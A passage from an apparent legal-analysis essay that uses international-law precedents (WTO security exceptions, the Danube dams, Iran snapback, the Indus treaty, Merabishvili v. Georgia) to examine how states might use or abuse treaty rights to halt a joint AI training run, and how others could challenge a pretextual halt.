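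The halting state would reply that the whaling convention gave Japan less freedom than a self-judging clause gives a member. The words "thinks fit" covered the conditions of a permit but not the requirement of a scientific purpose, whereas "considers" in the halt clause covers the danger itself. That difference is real, but the Court also reviewed the number of whales, even though the convention expressly let the government set limits on it. Some judges also found the reasoning unconvincing. Judge Xue complained in *Separate opinion of Judge Xue* that the majority had paid too little attention to interpreting the convention, and that its conclusions therefore lacked some coherence.

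### Security exceptions in trade law

Article XXI of the GATT lets a WTO member take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". According to the Jean Monnet Program's course materials, *Security Exceptions* (2025), no panel had to interpret this article until Ukraine brought a case against Russia.

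Russia had required road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to go through Belarus, and had banned the transit of some goods. It invoked the security exception and argued that the panel had no jurisdiction to review its decision. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review the decision.

The WTO panel report *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) rejected the view that a member's own judgment of the danger is final. The panel held that it had to decide objectively whether there was an emergency. A member could generally define its own essential security interests, but good faith prevented it from relabelling ordinary trade interests as security. It could also decide for itself whether a measure was necessary, as long as the measure met "a minimum requirement of plausibility". A measure would fail this test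 only if it was so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that the member could not plausibly have adopted it to protect those security interests.

The panel found support in the drafting history. In July 1947 Australia's delegate agreed to the security exception after the American delegate assured him that it would be subject to the draft's complaints procedure.

Russia passed the test easily, describing its security interests mainly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, refugees and sanctions. The panel called this "minimally satisfactory" because the emergency was close to war, which made the interests obvious. A state in a less serious emergency would have to explain itself in more detail. Ukraine argued that Russia was retaliating against Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that the 2016 restrictions were a direct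 response to that agreement, but regarded this as "only a partial explanation". In *Separating the Political from the Economic*, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen analysed the trade involved and found "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions.

A measure failed the plausibility test in 2020. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017, and a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began showing the programmes of beIN, a Qatari company. Qatar complained under the WTO's treaty on intellectual property, which has a nearly identical security exception. It said that Saudi measures had prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers and that the authorities had not prosecuted beoutQ.

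The WTO panel accepted that the break in relations was an emergency and that protection from terrorism and extremism was an essential security interest. It also accepted the obstacles to hiring lawyers, because Saudi Arabia wanted to end all contact between its people and Qataris. But it found the failure to prosecute implausible as a security measure, in a passage quoted by Qatar's Government Communications Office. According to Terence Stewart's analysis for WITA, an American trade association, the panel saw no factual connection between this failure and the break with Qatar. Saudi officials could presumably have prosecuted a pirate without dealing with any Qataris.

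The ruling never became binding. IELP Blog's *Ad Hoc Appeal Arbitration under DSU Article 25* (2020) reports that Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020, when the WTO Appellate Body could no longer hear cases. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) records that Qatar agreed to end the dispute in April 2022 without asking WTO members to adopt the report.

The United States lost next, in a case China brought against its duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. It had imposed them for reasons of national security, but a WTO (2022) panel found that it had not done so in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Kobayashi explains in a Japanese case note, *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, that the panel required an emergency at least comparable to war in gravity. The duties failed on that objective condition, so the case adds little on how to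 review a state's own judgment.

The Office of the United States Trade Representative, or USTR (2022), responded that "issues of national security cannot be reviewed in WTO dispute settlement" and said the United States had held this position for more than 70 years. The assurance to Australia in 1947 fits poorly with that claim, though it does not settle how closely a panel may review such issues. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* argues that the words about war and emergency describe the state's action, and that "it considers" therefore covers those words too, so the state also decides whether there is an emergency.

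A notice from the law firm Wiley, *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, pointed out that an appeal would put the disputes on hold indefinitely. The United States also planned to ask the WTO's members for an authoritative interpretation of the exception.

The American position would work against the United States in a project like MacAskill's, where the kill switches are meant to restrain it. If a self-judging clause made each member's judgment of the danger final, any of the other eight founders could stop the American-led project for 90 days, and the United States would have no legal way to challenge the halt. It might therefore prefer some review of halts, even though it opposes review of its tariffs.

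### The danger and the response

The four clauses leave different questions to the state.

| Clause | What the state judges | What a tribunal can examine |
|---|---|---|
| GATT security exception | Whether its measure is necessary and, in general, which security interests are essential | Whether there was a war or emergency, and whether the measure plausibly protects those interests |
| France–Djibouti convention | Whether helping is likely to harm its essential interests | Good faith, and whether the stated reasons fit the clause |
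| Whaling convention | The conditions of a permit | Whether the killing is for research |
| Self-judging halt clause | Whether the run poses a serious danger | Good faith, and perhaps the length and scope of the halt |

Under the GATT, the panel decides whether an emergency exists and leaves the response largely to the state. The halt clause almost reverses this by letting the member judge the danger without specifying who judges the response. A tribunal could therefore accept the government's belief that the run was dangerous and still ask whether a 90-day halt was a reasonable response. The ICJ's 2020 judgment on the mansion in Paris supports this approach.

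The halting state would object that nobody can judge the length of a halt without judging the danger, because a graver danger justifies a longer halt. This is partly true, but a tribunal could follow the whaling case and start from the government's own account. If the government wrote in its two-page statement that testers needed three weeks to find the fault, it would have to explain the other 69 days. If it gave no estimate, the tribunal would have less to work with, so governments would have a reason to say as little as possible unless the treaty required them to explain the length of a halt.

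Small changes in wording would affect how much of a member's decision a tribunal could review. A clause allowing a member to take "any measure it considers necessary" would let the government judge the response as well as the danger. Negotiators who wanted more review could instead list what a member must take into account. In a WTO dispute over bananas, arbitrators reviewed a decision that a party could take "if that party considers" certain conditions met. They could do so because the same article set out the principles the party had to apply when considering them.

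### One real test result

The example halt would almost certainly pass the trade panels' plausibility test. Stopping a training run is an obvious way to protect people from it, and the government has a real test result. The comparable run at home would probably not change the outcome. In the Russian case, the panel did not think the restrictions were implausible just because some trade continued across the border that Russia claimed to be securing.

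The halting state needs no excuse for leaving alone a national run that the project approved, unless the treaty requires it to treat that run and the halted one alike. Without that requirement, the eight would lack the basis Qatar had for challenging only the decision to leave a run alone, and not the halt itself. Saudi Arabia needed an excuse because its treaty obliged it to provide for criminal prosecution of large-scale piracy.

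There is a good reason to keep the threshold low. Suppose engineers discovered a month later that a fault in the test had caused the worrying result. The government was wrong, but its fear was plausible when it acted. If a tribunal reviewed the facts with hindsight, the government could face a claim for up to $1.8 billion. The next government with an alarming result might then wait for a second test when it ought to stop the run.

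The same low threshold would protect a dishonest government, because worrying results are easy to find. Suppose the project runs 200 safety tests on a harmless model, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. A government that wanted to delay the project would usually only have to wait for a false alarm. It could then report the result accurately, and the halt would be plausible even though the government did not believe the result mattered.

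Negotiators could reduce this problem by naming in advance the tests that can justify a halt. With five tests, the probability of a false alarm would fall to about 5%. But members would then lose the power to react to an unforeseen danger, which may be when they need it most.

A better clause would require stronger justification the longer a halt lasts. For the first week, a plausible fear would be enough. After that, the government would have to show that continuing the halt was reasonable in relation to its stated aim, as Japan had to do for its whaling programme. An honest government could use the week to repeat the test and consult other experts. A government acting on a pretext would gain little from seven days, because its developer needs much longer to catch up. In the example, the first week would cost the other members $140 million, and the government would have to justify the remaining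 83 days, which would cost them another $1.66 billion.

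## States that blocked or stopped a common undertaking

A state that uses a halt right stops an undertaking it belongs to and has helped to pay for. States have blocked shared undertakings by voting against new members of an organisation, abandoning a half-built dam and freezing a treaty on rivers. None of them used a clause quite like a halt right, but their disputes help to show which excuses a tribunal accepts from a state that blocks its partners, and how the partners may respond.

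### Votes on United Nations membership

In 1947 the Soviet Union was blocking Italy and Finland from joining the United Nations. It offered to vote for them if Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania could join too. Any permanent member of the Security Council can stop an admission, so its vote resembles a halt right.

The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether a member could lawfully make its vote on admitting a state depend on conditions that the UN Charter doesn't list. Article 4 opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and that the UN judges able and willing to carry them out. The ICJ's advisory opinion in *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948) held, by nine votes to six, that this list is complete. A member that thinks a candidate meets the conditions can't demand something else in return for its vote. It may still weigh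 any political factor that it can reasonably and in good faith connect with the listed conditions, such as a candidate's record of threatening its neighbours.

By the same reasoning, a member could not use a halt under a risk-based clause to extract concessions. Suppose the halting state offered to let the run resume once the project shared its training methods with the national developer. That condition would have nothing to do with danger, and the offer would give the eight the evidence of purpose they lack.

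The General Assembly had asked only about what members say when they vote, and the International Court of Justice remarked that the reasons behind the vote itself belong to a mental process that nobody can control. A member could presumably vote no for a forbidden reason if it kept that reason to itself. The halting state would find it harder to hide such a reason, because the eight can compare its stated reason with how it treats its own developer.

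Four of the International Court of Justice's six dissenters, Judges Basdevant, Winiarski, McNair and Read, read the conditions in Article 4 as a minimum. Once a candidate met them, each member could decide on political grounds whether to admit it. A government would want a tribunal to read an unconditional halt clause in much the same way. But even these judges required members to act in good faith and in keeping with the UN's purposes, which supports the argument's first premise more strongly than the majority opinion alone.

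Judge Azevedo, who voted with the majority, went further and wrote that misuse of a right no longer depends on bad intentions. In his view, judges can compare how a state uses a right with what is normal, given the right's social purpose. This applies Josserand's purpose test to states, but no other judge signed the opinion.

The parallel with a halt is closest for the risk-based clause, which has stated conditions like those in Article 4. The parallel is weaker in its consequences, because a vote against a candidate delays an outsider's admission, while a halt stops work that the other members are paying for. The opinion was also only advisory, and in December 1955 the United Nations admitted sixteen states in one package, much as the Soviet Union had wanted.

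### South Africa and the General Assembly

South Africa's rule over South West Africa raised the question of how long one state may hold out against the rest of an organisation. In October 1954 the General Assembly adopted a rule requiring a two-thirds majority for decisions on reports and petitions about the territory, and the ICJ approved it. The *Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht* (1955) warned that persistent refusal to follow recommendations could become an abuse, and held that South Africa had to consider each recommendation in good faith and explain any refusal.

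The eight could use this reasoning during the halt. If the project's governing body formally recommended a joint review each week, the halting state would have to answer a dozen times in 90 days, and refusing without explanation would look worse each time. The reasoning would also apply to a member that ordered one halt after another. Five halts of 90 days would stop a run for 450 days, even if each halt looked defensible on its own.

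Lauterpacht's view is only one judge's, though, and South Africa was governing the territory under an international mandate. Members of an AI project would create a halt right to let one of them defy the majority, so a tribunal would probably tolerate more defiance from a halting state than Lauterpacht would have allowed South Africa.

### Greece's promise about NATO

Greece spent decades in a dispute with its northern neighbour over the name Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region. In a 1995 Interim Accord, Greece promised not to object if its neighbour applied to join international organisations to which Greece belonged. It kept the right to object if the organisation was going to call the country anything other than "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", its provisional name at the United Nations. At its Bucharest summit in April 2008, NATO put off inviting the country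 to join until the two governments had settled the name.

Greece's neighbour, now called North Macedonia, sued, and in 2011 the ICJ held by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken its promise not to object to the country joining international organisations. Greece argued that NATO decides by consensus, so the decision belonged to the whole alliance. The judges looked at Greece's own conduct, including its diplomatic letters and its prime minister's statements, and found that it had objected. Greece also argued that it could object because its neighbour meant to go on calling itself the Republic of Macedonia. The judges replied that Greece could object only if the organisation itself would use a name other than the provisional one, and NATO would have used the provisional one.

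Greece lost because it had given up most of its freedom to object and the remaining exception did not apply. The result did not depend on abuse of rights or on whether Greece's worries about the name were sincere. The eight would be in nearly as strong a position as Greece's opponent if the project's treaty barred members from obstructing an approved run except on listed safety grounds. They would only have to show that the state had stopped the run and that none of the grounds applied.

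NATO's rules gave Greece a say over new members, but Greece made a promise in the 1995 accord that limited it. If a halt clause were unconditional and no similar promise limited its use, the eight parties would again have to argue about good faith.

### The Danube dams

The closest case to a halted joint project concerns a stretch of the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a system of dams, locks and power plants there to produce electricity, improve navigation and prevent floods. They were to share the costs and the electricity equally and jointly own the most important works. The treaty called the project "a single and indivisible operational system of works".

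A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, was to send water down a canal to a 720-megawatt plant at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia. The plant would run mainly during peak demand, releasing water in surges. A second dam downstream at Nagymaros, in Hungary, would even out the surges and generate another 158 megawatts.

On 13 May 1989 Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros until 31 July so that experts could study the ecological risks. The suspension was to last 79 days, about as long as the example halt. Hungary then extended it to the end of October, stopped work at Dunakiliti too, and abandoned Nagymaros on 27 October. The dam at Gabčíkovo was already 85% complete. Three months before the first suspension, Hungary had agreed to finish the project 15 months sooner.

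Hungary feared for the Danube's plants and animals, and for the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. A committee of its Academy of Sciences said the risk of building to the original plan was unacceptable, but admitted it did not know enough to say the harm would happen. A government that halts a training run after one worrying test would probably get similar advice.

The similarity does not extend to the treaty's text, since both governments accepted before the ICJ that the 1977 treaty let neither of them suspend the work alone. Hungary therefore had no right to halt the work that it could abuse, and it needed an excuse from outside the treaty.

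### Why Hungary's plea of necessity failed

In *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary pleaded necessity, a defence in customary law for a state that breaks an obligation in order to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must be the only way to protect that interest and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. A state that helped cause the emergency cannot use the defence. The ICJ added that the state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met these conditions.

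The Court readily accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but found that Hungary had not sufficiently established a peril. Neither uncertainty, however serious, nor "mere apprehension" was enough. A distant peril can count as imminent, but only if the state shows at the time that it is certain and inevitable. The Hungarian scientists had said they would need at least five years of monitoring after the works were finished to predict the effects reliably.

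Hungary also had other ways to deal with the dangers it feared. It could have added gravel to the river below Nagymaros to offset erosion, or treated river water to supply Budapest with drinking water. These measures would have cost more, but the Court did not accept the extra cost as an excuse. The governments were also still negotiating, and might have changed the project without abandoning it.

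Hungary's conduct also counted against it. It had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, asked to slow the work in 1983 for mainly economic reasons, and asked to speed it up in 1989, just before stopping it. The Court concluded that Hungary could not have relied on a state of necessity even if one had existed, because Hungary had helped bring it about.

Both sides had submitted extensive scientific evidence, and the judges decided the case without saying which side's science was better. Judges in an AI dispute could likewise ask what the government knew at the time and what else it could have done, without predicting for themselves whether a disaster would occur.

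A halting state would need to plead necessity only if its halt clause did not cover the halt, for instance because the test result fell below a risk-based threshold. The defence would then almost certainly fail, because one worrying result creates the kind of uncertainty the Court found insufficient, and the state could have tried a shorter halt or a joint review. If the state had recently voted to speed up the run, its position would closely resemble Hungary's.

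Even an honest government would fail to justify a halt under the general international law that lets a state act in an emergency. Experts disagree about whether an AI system could escape human control, so they can hardly show that it certainly will, and a government that waited for certainty might act too late. The Danube case is strong evidence that a joint AI project needs its own halt right. A halt clause is worth negotiating because it can protect a government that acts on a fear it cannot yet prove.

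Even a successful plea of necessity would give limited protection. Hungary accepted that it would still have to compensate its partner, and the International Court of Justice said that the duty to perform a treaty revives as soon as the necessity ends. A government that stopped a run out of necessity would therefore have to let it resume once engineers had removed the danger.

### Czechoslovakia carries on alone

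Czechoslovakia had spent heavily on a power plant that could not work without the dam at Dunakiliti. It protested repeatedly and negotiated for two years. In November 1991 it began to build a substitute, known as Variant C, about 10 kilometres upstream, where both banks were on its territory. In October 1992 it dammed the Danube there and diverted most of the river's water into the canal.

By then Hungary had declared the treaty at an end, but the ICJ held that this declaration had no legal effect. Slovakia, which inherited the project when Czechoslovakia split in 1993, defended Variant C as the closest possible approximation to what the treaty required. It took the idea from Lauterpacht, who had written in 1956 that when one party makes it impossible to apply a legal instrument literally, the others may apply it in the way closest to its primary object.

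The judges declined to decide whether such a principle exists, but held that it could apply only within the limits of the treaty, and that Variant C was outside them. The treaty provided for joint ownership and joint operation, which by definition one party cannot carry out alone. Czechoslovakia controlled the system, ran it for its own benefit, and was taking 80 to 90% of the river's water. Hungary had agreed to divert the river only as part of a shared operation, and did not lose its right to a fair share of the water by breaking the treaty.

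Slovakia also argued that Czechoslovakia had been limiting the damage, as an injured party should. The Court answered that a state may receive less compensation if it fails to limit damage, but it cannot justify an unlawful act by its wish to do so.

Its last defence was that Variant C was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act intended to make another state stop breaking the law. The injured state must first ask the wrongdoer to stop, and its response must be proportionate to the injury. The International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary had acted unlawfully and that Czechoslovakia had asked it to resume work. But it held that taking control of a shared river was out of proportion to the injury.

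The Court distinguished between preparing Variant C and putting it into operation, and held that Czechoslovakia broke the law only when it dammed the river. Its building work on its own territory from November 1991 was lawful because it could still have abandoned the works if the two governments had reached agreement.

Both states had therefore acted wrongfully, and the treaty remained in force between them. The International Court of Justice added that good faith obliges the parties to apply a treaty reasonably and in a way that lets them achieve its purpose. This is useful to the eight because it ties good faith to the purpose of a joint project as well as to the wording of each clause.

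### Restarting a halted run

The eight might want to carry on without their partner, as Czechoslovakia did, by taking the last saved copy of the partly trained model and continuing the training in data centres outside the halting state. Czechoslovakia lost even though its partner was in the wrong, so proving that the halt was an abuse would not automatically make the restart lawful.

The eight would have a better case than Czechoslovakia in one respect, because the Danube treaty required both parties to act together, whereas a project that normally decides by majority vote can train a model without every member's agreement. The ICJ's 2020 judgment on the mansion in Paris suggests that an arbitrary halt might be invalid. If the halt was invalid, a restart ordered by the project's governing body could comply with the treaty. In MacAskill's design, eight of the nine founders would be more than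 the two-thirds needed to decrypt the model weights.

The eight would have to keep the halting state's rights intact, including its votes, its access to the finished model and its share of the revenue. If they moved the run into a separate company that they alone owned, they would repeat Czechoslovakia's mistake of turning a shared project into a private one.

The distinction between preparation and operation lets the other states prepare while they wait. They could reserve computing time, prepare data and test a substitute data centre, since they could drop all this if the halting state agreed to resume. Copying the model weights out of the project's secure systems would be riskier, because if the treaty forbids copying, doing so is a breach even if no one resumes training.

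A countermeasure aimed at the halting state's apparent motive would probably be safer than restarting the joint run. The eight could suspend the project's approval of the national developer's run for as long as the halt lasted. This would remove the suspected commercial advantage and be easy to reverse. The joint run would stay stopped, so the eight would not be relying on the warning being false. The halting state would also find it hard to argue that the suspension was disproportionate, because it had just imposed a similar pause itself.

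Any countermeasure is legally risky because it is lawful only if the halt was a breach. If a tribunal later upheld the halt, it would treat the eight as the wrongdoers, even if they had sincerely believed the halt was a breach.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

A recent dispute involved a clause that looks much more like a halt right. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal, lifted UN sanctions and created a way to bring them back, known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of an issue it "believes" to be significant non-performance. The sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted.

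Under the snapback procedure for the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a participant's complaint of significant non-performance would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so France or the United Kingdom could restore the sanctions alone, even if Russia and China objected. Like a halt right, snapback let one state undo a common arrangement against the wishes of the others.

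France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback mechanism in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which restores UN sanctions, on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. The deal capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, and Iran had reached 60%. The three governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the Security Council's fifteen votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned overnight on 27–28 September.

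Iran, Russia and China called this a misuse of the mechanism. They said that the Europeans had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own commitments, for example by keeping sanctions that they should have lifted in October 2023. Iran also described its extra enrichment as a lawful response to the 2018 American withdrawal from the deal. The Europeans answered that they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches justified their actions. On 18 October 2025 the three objecting states declared that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions had expired.

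The objections concerned who could use the power and which steps had to come first, probably because the word "believes" left little room to argue that Iran's breaches were not serious enough. The same kind of objection had succeeded in August 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other members of the Council replied that it was no longer a participant, and the sanctions did not return.

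A state that halts a run under a self-judging clause should expect similar objections. The others may say that it skipped a required consultation, or that it lost its right to halt by failing to supply the computing power it had promised. A treaty should settle in advance whether missed contributions forfeit that right. Forfeiture would encourage members to contribute, but it could also prevent a state that is behind on its contributions from halting a model it has correctly identified as dangerous.

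Snapback is only partly comparable to a halt, because it punished one state for its alleged breaches after 30 days' notice, while a halt stops a project for everyone at once, possibly when nobody is at fault. Resolution 2231 gave no court the power to decide which side was right, so each side acted on its own reading of the law. A similar dispute in an AI project could mean that a run stopped at some data centres and continued at others.

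### The Indus treaty in abeyance

India's suspension of the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan reached a tribunal. The treaty gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan the use of three western ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if it keeps to the treaty's design limits. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025, India blamed Pakistan and announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan renounced its support for cross-border terrorism.

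An arbitral tribunal was already hearing Pakistan's complaint about two Indian hydroelectric plants. India refused to take part and said the World Bank had set up the tribunal in breach of the treaty. In June 2025 the tribunal held unanimously that it could still hear the case despite India's announcement, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025). On 31 August 2026 it held, again unanimously, that the treaty remained fully in force.

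The Indus Waters Treaty has no clause that lets one side suspend it, as Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) notes, and only a new agreement between India and Pakistan can end it. The tribunal therefore looked for a ground for suspension in general international law, relying on India's public statements because India had sent no arguments. According to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026), the tribunal found no rule that lets a state suspend a treaty because of its sovereignty. It also found that terrorism, even if India's allegation was true, did not breach a treaty that deals only with the use of water.

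India also cited population growth, energy needs, better dam technology, terrorism and climate change. A fundamental change of circumstances can end a treaty, but the tribunal found that these changes were foreseeable, not central to the original consent, or too slight in their effect on India's obligations. The ICJ had rejected a similar argument from Hungary, partly because advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen.

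A member with no right to halt an AI project would face the same difficulty if it said that AI had become more dangerous than it expected. MacAskill's draft preamble, for example, commits the members to minimising the risk of losing control of AGI, so they would struggle to argue that this risk was unforeseen.

Another of India's complaints is closer to abuse of rights. India said Pakistan had interfered with its treaty rights by repeatedly objecting to Indian power plants and starting legal proceedings. The tribunal said the treaty expressly allows such objections, so Pakistan had not broken it by making them. A halting state could rely on this, since it would also be using a procedure the others had agreed to. But according to ThePrint, the tribunal also noted that India had not alleged any abuse of process. It did not decide what would follow if a state used the objections procedure merely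 to delay its neighbour's dams.

The tribunal also considered whether India's suspension could be a lawful countermeasure. It found that the suspension would stop the parties from resuming performance of the treaty and would disable the procedures for settling disputes. By the same reasoning, if the eight answered a halt by expelling the halting state or shutting down the project's arbitration procedure, their response would be much harder to defend than a temporary suspension of benefits.

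The tribunal also barred India from pouring concrete above set levels in two parts of its Ratle plant, because reinforced concrete is very hard to remove. The bar lasts until 90 days after a neutral expert rules on the design. Ahmed and Saaliq (2026), in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*, expect that ruling in July 2027. The tribunal's reasoning fits the Danube judgment, where the preparatory works were lawful because Czechoslovakia could still abandon them. Members preparing to restart a run would do well to favour steps they can undo.

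India rejected the award at once. Its foreign ministry said that the decision to hold the treaty in abeyance "remains in force", according to Arab News. Bhutta (2026), in *Hague court upends India's IWT move*, reports that India has also stopped providing water data that the treaty requires. The ministry said on 20 November that its position had not changed (The New Indian Express, *MEA says Indus Waters Treaty stance unchanged*, 2026).

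India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty has so far had little effect on the flow of water. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) explains that India can use little more of the western rivers until it builds reservoirs, which takes years. A kill switch has no such physical limit, so a state that refused to accept a ruling against its halt could keep the AI run stopped from the first day, unless the other members had a way to restart it.

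## Proving that a safety halt was a pretext

Hungary had no right to suspend the Danube works and India had none to suspend the Indus treaty, so their opponents did not have to prove either government's real motive. A state with a halt right is in a stronger position. The eight complaining states would have to convince a tribunal that the worrying test result was not the real reason for the halt, or that the halt made no sense as a response.

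### Who has to prove what

International courts presume that a state acts in good faith. The halting government therefore does not have to prove its sincerity, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the eight parties challenging the halt lose. In 2023 the ICJ required "compelling evidence," which means more than a slight advantage, but it did not say how much more.

The ICJ has no single standard of proof. Bills finds in a thesis that the court asks for "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence of grave allegations and only "sufficient" evidence in other cases. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) treats such phrases as different names for a few familiar standards. The eight would only need stronger evidence than the halting state under one of these standards, but would have to prove the pretext to near-certainty under the highest, proof beyond reasonable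 doubt.

Accusing a government of using a safety concern as a pretext is serious, but much less serious than accusing it of genocide. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has required fully conclusive evidence for genocide charges, according to *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023). In *Croatia v Serbia* (2015), the ICJ asked whether an intent to destroy a group was the "only reasonable inference" from a pattern of conduct. A dispute about a delayed training run hardly warrants that test, though a halting state would like a tribunal to adopt it because a single reasonable innocent explanation would then defeat the claim.

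A court may accept that a measure looks like a pretext and still reject the claim. Lo Giacco describes a case in which Ukraine accused Russia of using a supposed threat of religious extremism to search and detain Crimean Tatars. In January 2024 the ICJ accepted that the threat appeared, for some of the measures, to be a pretext for targeting people over their religion or politics. But Ukraine had sued under a convention on racial discrimination, and it lost on this point because it had not proved that the measures were based on ethnic origin. The eight would have an easier task, because the 2023 test covers any purpose other than the one the right exists to serve. If they showed that safety was not the purpose of the halt, it would matter less whether the government wanted to help its developer or to punish an ally.

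The halting state holds the test result and the records of its decision. The ICJ faced a similar imbalance in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. It held that Albania's control of those waters did not shift the burden of proof, but it let the United Kingdom rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt. A tribunal could allow the eight the same freedom. It would still struggle to interpret a refusal to hand over documents if the halting state said they contained secret intelligence.

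### Motive and fit

The eight could try to prove the government's motive with documents, witnesses and evidence of its conduct. Or they could leave motive aside and argue that the halt did not fit its stated aim, as Australia successfully argued about Japan's whaling programme. The trade panels' plausibility test is a much weaker version of this second approach.

Courts have good reasons to prefer the argument about fit over the one about motive. Basaran (2026), in *Abuse of Rights in International Law*, lists several worries about judging motive: the inquiry is too subjective, it makes existing rights less secure, and letting judges speculate about a government's state of mind gives them a great deal of power. Officials in the same government may also have different motives. If the science adviser feared the model while the trade minister wanted the delay, a tribunal would have to decide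 whose motive counted. A government can also accept a ruling that its halt was unreasonable more easily than a ruling that it lied.

Basaran argues that trade and investment tribunals use "discrimination" and "arbitrariness" to reach the same result as a finding of abuse. He goes too far when he writes that the judges in US–Shrimp found the American motive discriminatory, since they ruled on how the ban worked and never accused the United States of bad faith. His main point is sound, though, and it suits a joint AI project. He thinks such review works best among states closely bound by a founding treaty, because they can expect more of one another.

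The argument about fit can wrongly count against an honest government that panicked and never thought to check its own developer's run. It can also fail to expose a government that lies carefully. If the national developer had just finished training, the government could halt every comparable run in the country without setting that developer back, and its conduct would look consistent.

### Mixed motives in Merabishvili v. Georgia

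A government that halts a model may both fear the model and welcome the delay. The leading judgment on such mixed motives is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). It applies Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids states to restrict rights "for any purpose other than those for which they have been prescribed". According to the court's *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), applicants rarely invoke the article.

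Ivane Merabishvili, a former interior minister and briefly prime minister of Georgia, became secretary general of his party after it lost the 2012 election. In May 2013 an investigator from a regional prosecutor's office arrested him on charges that included vote-buying and misuse of public money, and a court kept him in detention until his conviction nine months later. He said the new government wanted him out of politics. He also said that on the night of 14 December 2013 officials secretly took him from his cell to the chief public prosecutor, who offered to free him in return for information about a former prime minister's death and a former president's bank accounts.

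The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, held that a government violates Article 18 if it used a permitted purpose as a cover, but not if it acted for that purpose and "also wanted to gain some other advantage". The judges therefore ask which purpose was predominant. This depends on all the circumstances, including how reprehensible the hidden purpose is, and the predominant purpose can change over time.

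Merabishvili had no direct proof of the night meeting. The judges held that "sufficiently strong, clear and concordant inferences" could meet their standard of proof, and that they could draw inferences when a government failed without good reason to supply evidence it alone held. Merabishvili's account was detailed and never changed. Two witnesses had heard a prison official say he had helped transport Merabishvili. The government claimed that the prison's cameras deleted footage after 24 hours, but a deputy minister had said the system kept it for a month. Investigators did not check the phone records of the officers involved and waited nearly three years to interview the prosecutor.

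The judges found that the meeting had taken place. By then the original grounds for detaining Merabishvili had weakened, and the judges concluded that getting the information had become the predominant purpose of his detention.

The judges rejected Merabishvili's broader claim of a political purpose because each sign of one had a possible innocent explanation. The prosecution of many former ministers might show a wish to destroy their party, but it could equally show a wish to deal with wrongdoing that nobody could punish while they were in power. A Georgian court had released his co-accused, another prominent party member, on bail. The same court later gave no reasons for refusing to release Merabishvili, which broke another article of the convention but did not prove a political purpose. A tribunal might likewise find a two-page statement inadequate without treating it as evidence of a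 pretext.

The judges split nine to eight on the result and also disagreed about the test. Judge Serghides, in the majority, thought that any proven improper purpose should be enough, because Article 18 says "any purpose". Three others in the majority feared that governments would combine a bad purpose with a good one. The eight dissenters accepted the test but disagreed with how the majority applied it. Raimondi, Spano and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion*, saw the meeting as an attempt to exploit a detention that continued for other reasons. If the detention's main purpose had been to extract information, they argued, the authorities must have been ready to drop a high-profile case in the middle of the trial, and nothing showed that they were. Only five of the 17 judges accepted both the test and the result without writing separately.

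Scholars have also criticized the predominant purpose test. *Rethinking the predominant purpose test under Article 18 ECHR* (2026) calls it ambiguous and blames this on careless borrowing from the French law on misuse of power. *When is a State's Hidden Agenda Proven* (2023) argues that the test raises the standard of proof for applicants in practice.

The test still suits halts better than Serghides's rule does. Any delay to the joint project helps a rival developer, and most ministers would notice that. If one improper thought made a halt unlawful, states with a leading AI company could hardly ever stop a run without legal risk.

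### From a prisoner to a training run

The European Court of Human Rights has admitted Article 18 complaints by Georgia and Ukraine against Russia, so governments can use the provision against each other. Those cases still concern restrictions on people's rights, and a dispute over a halt would differ from them in several ways.

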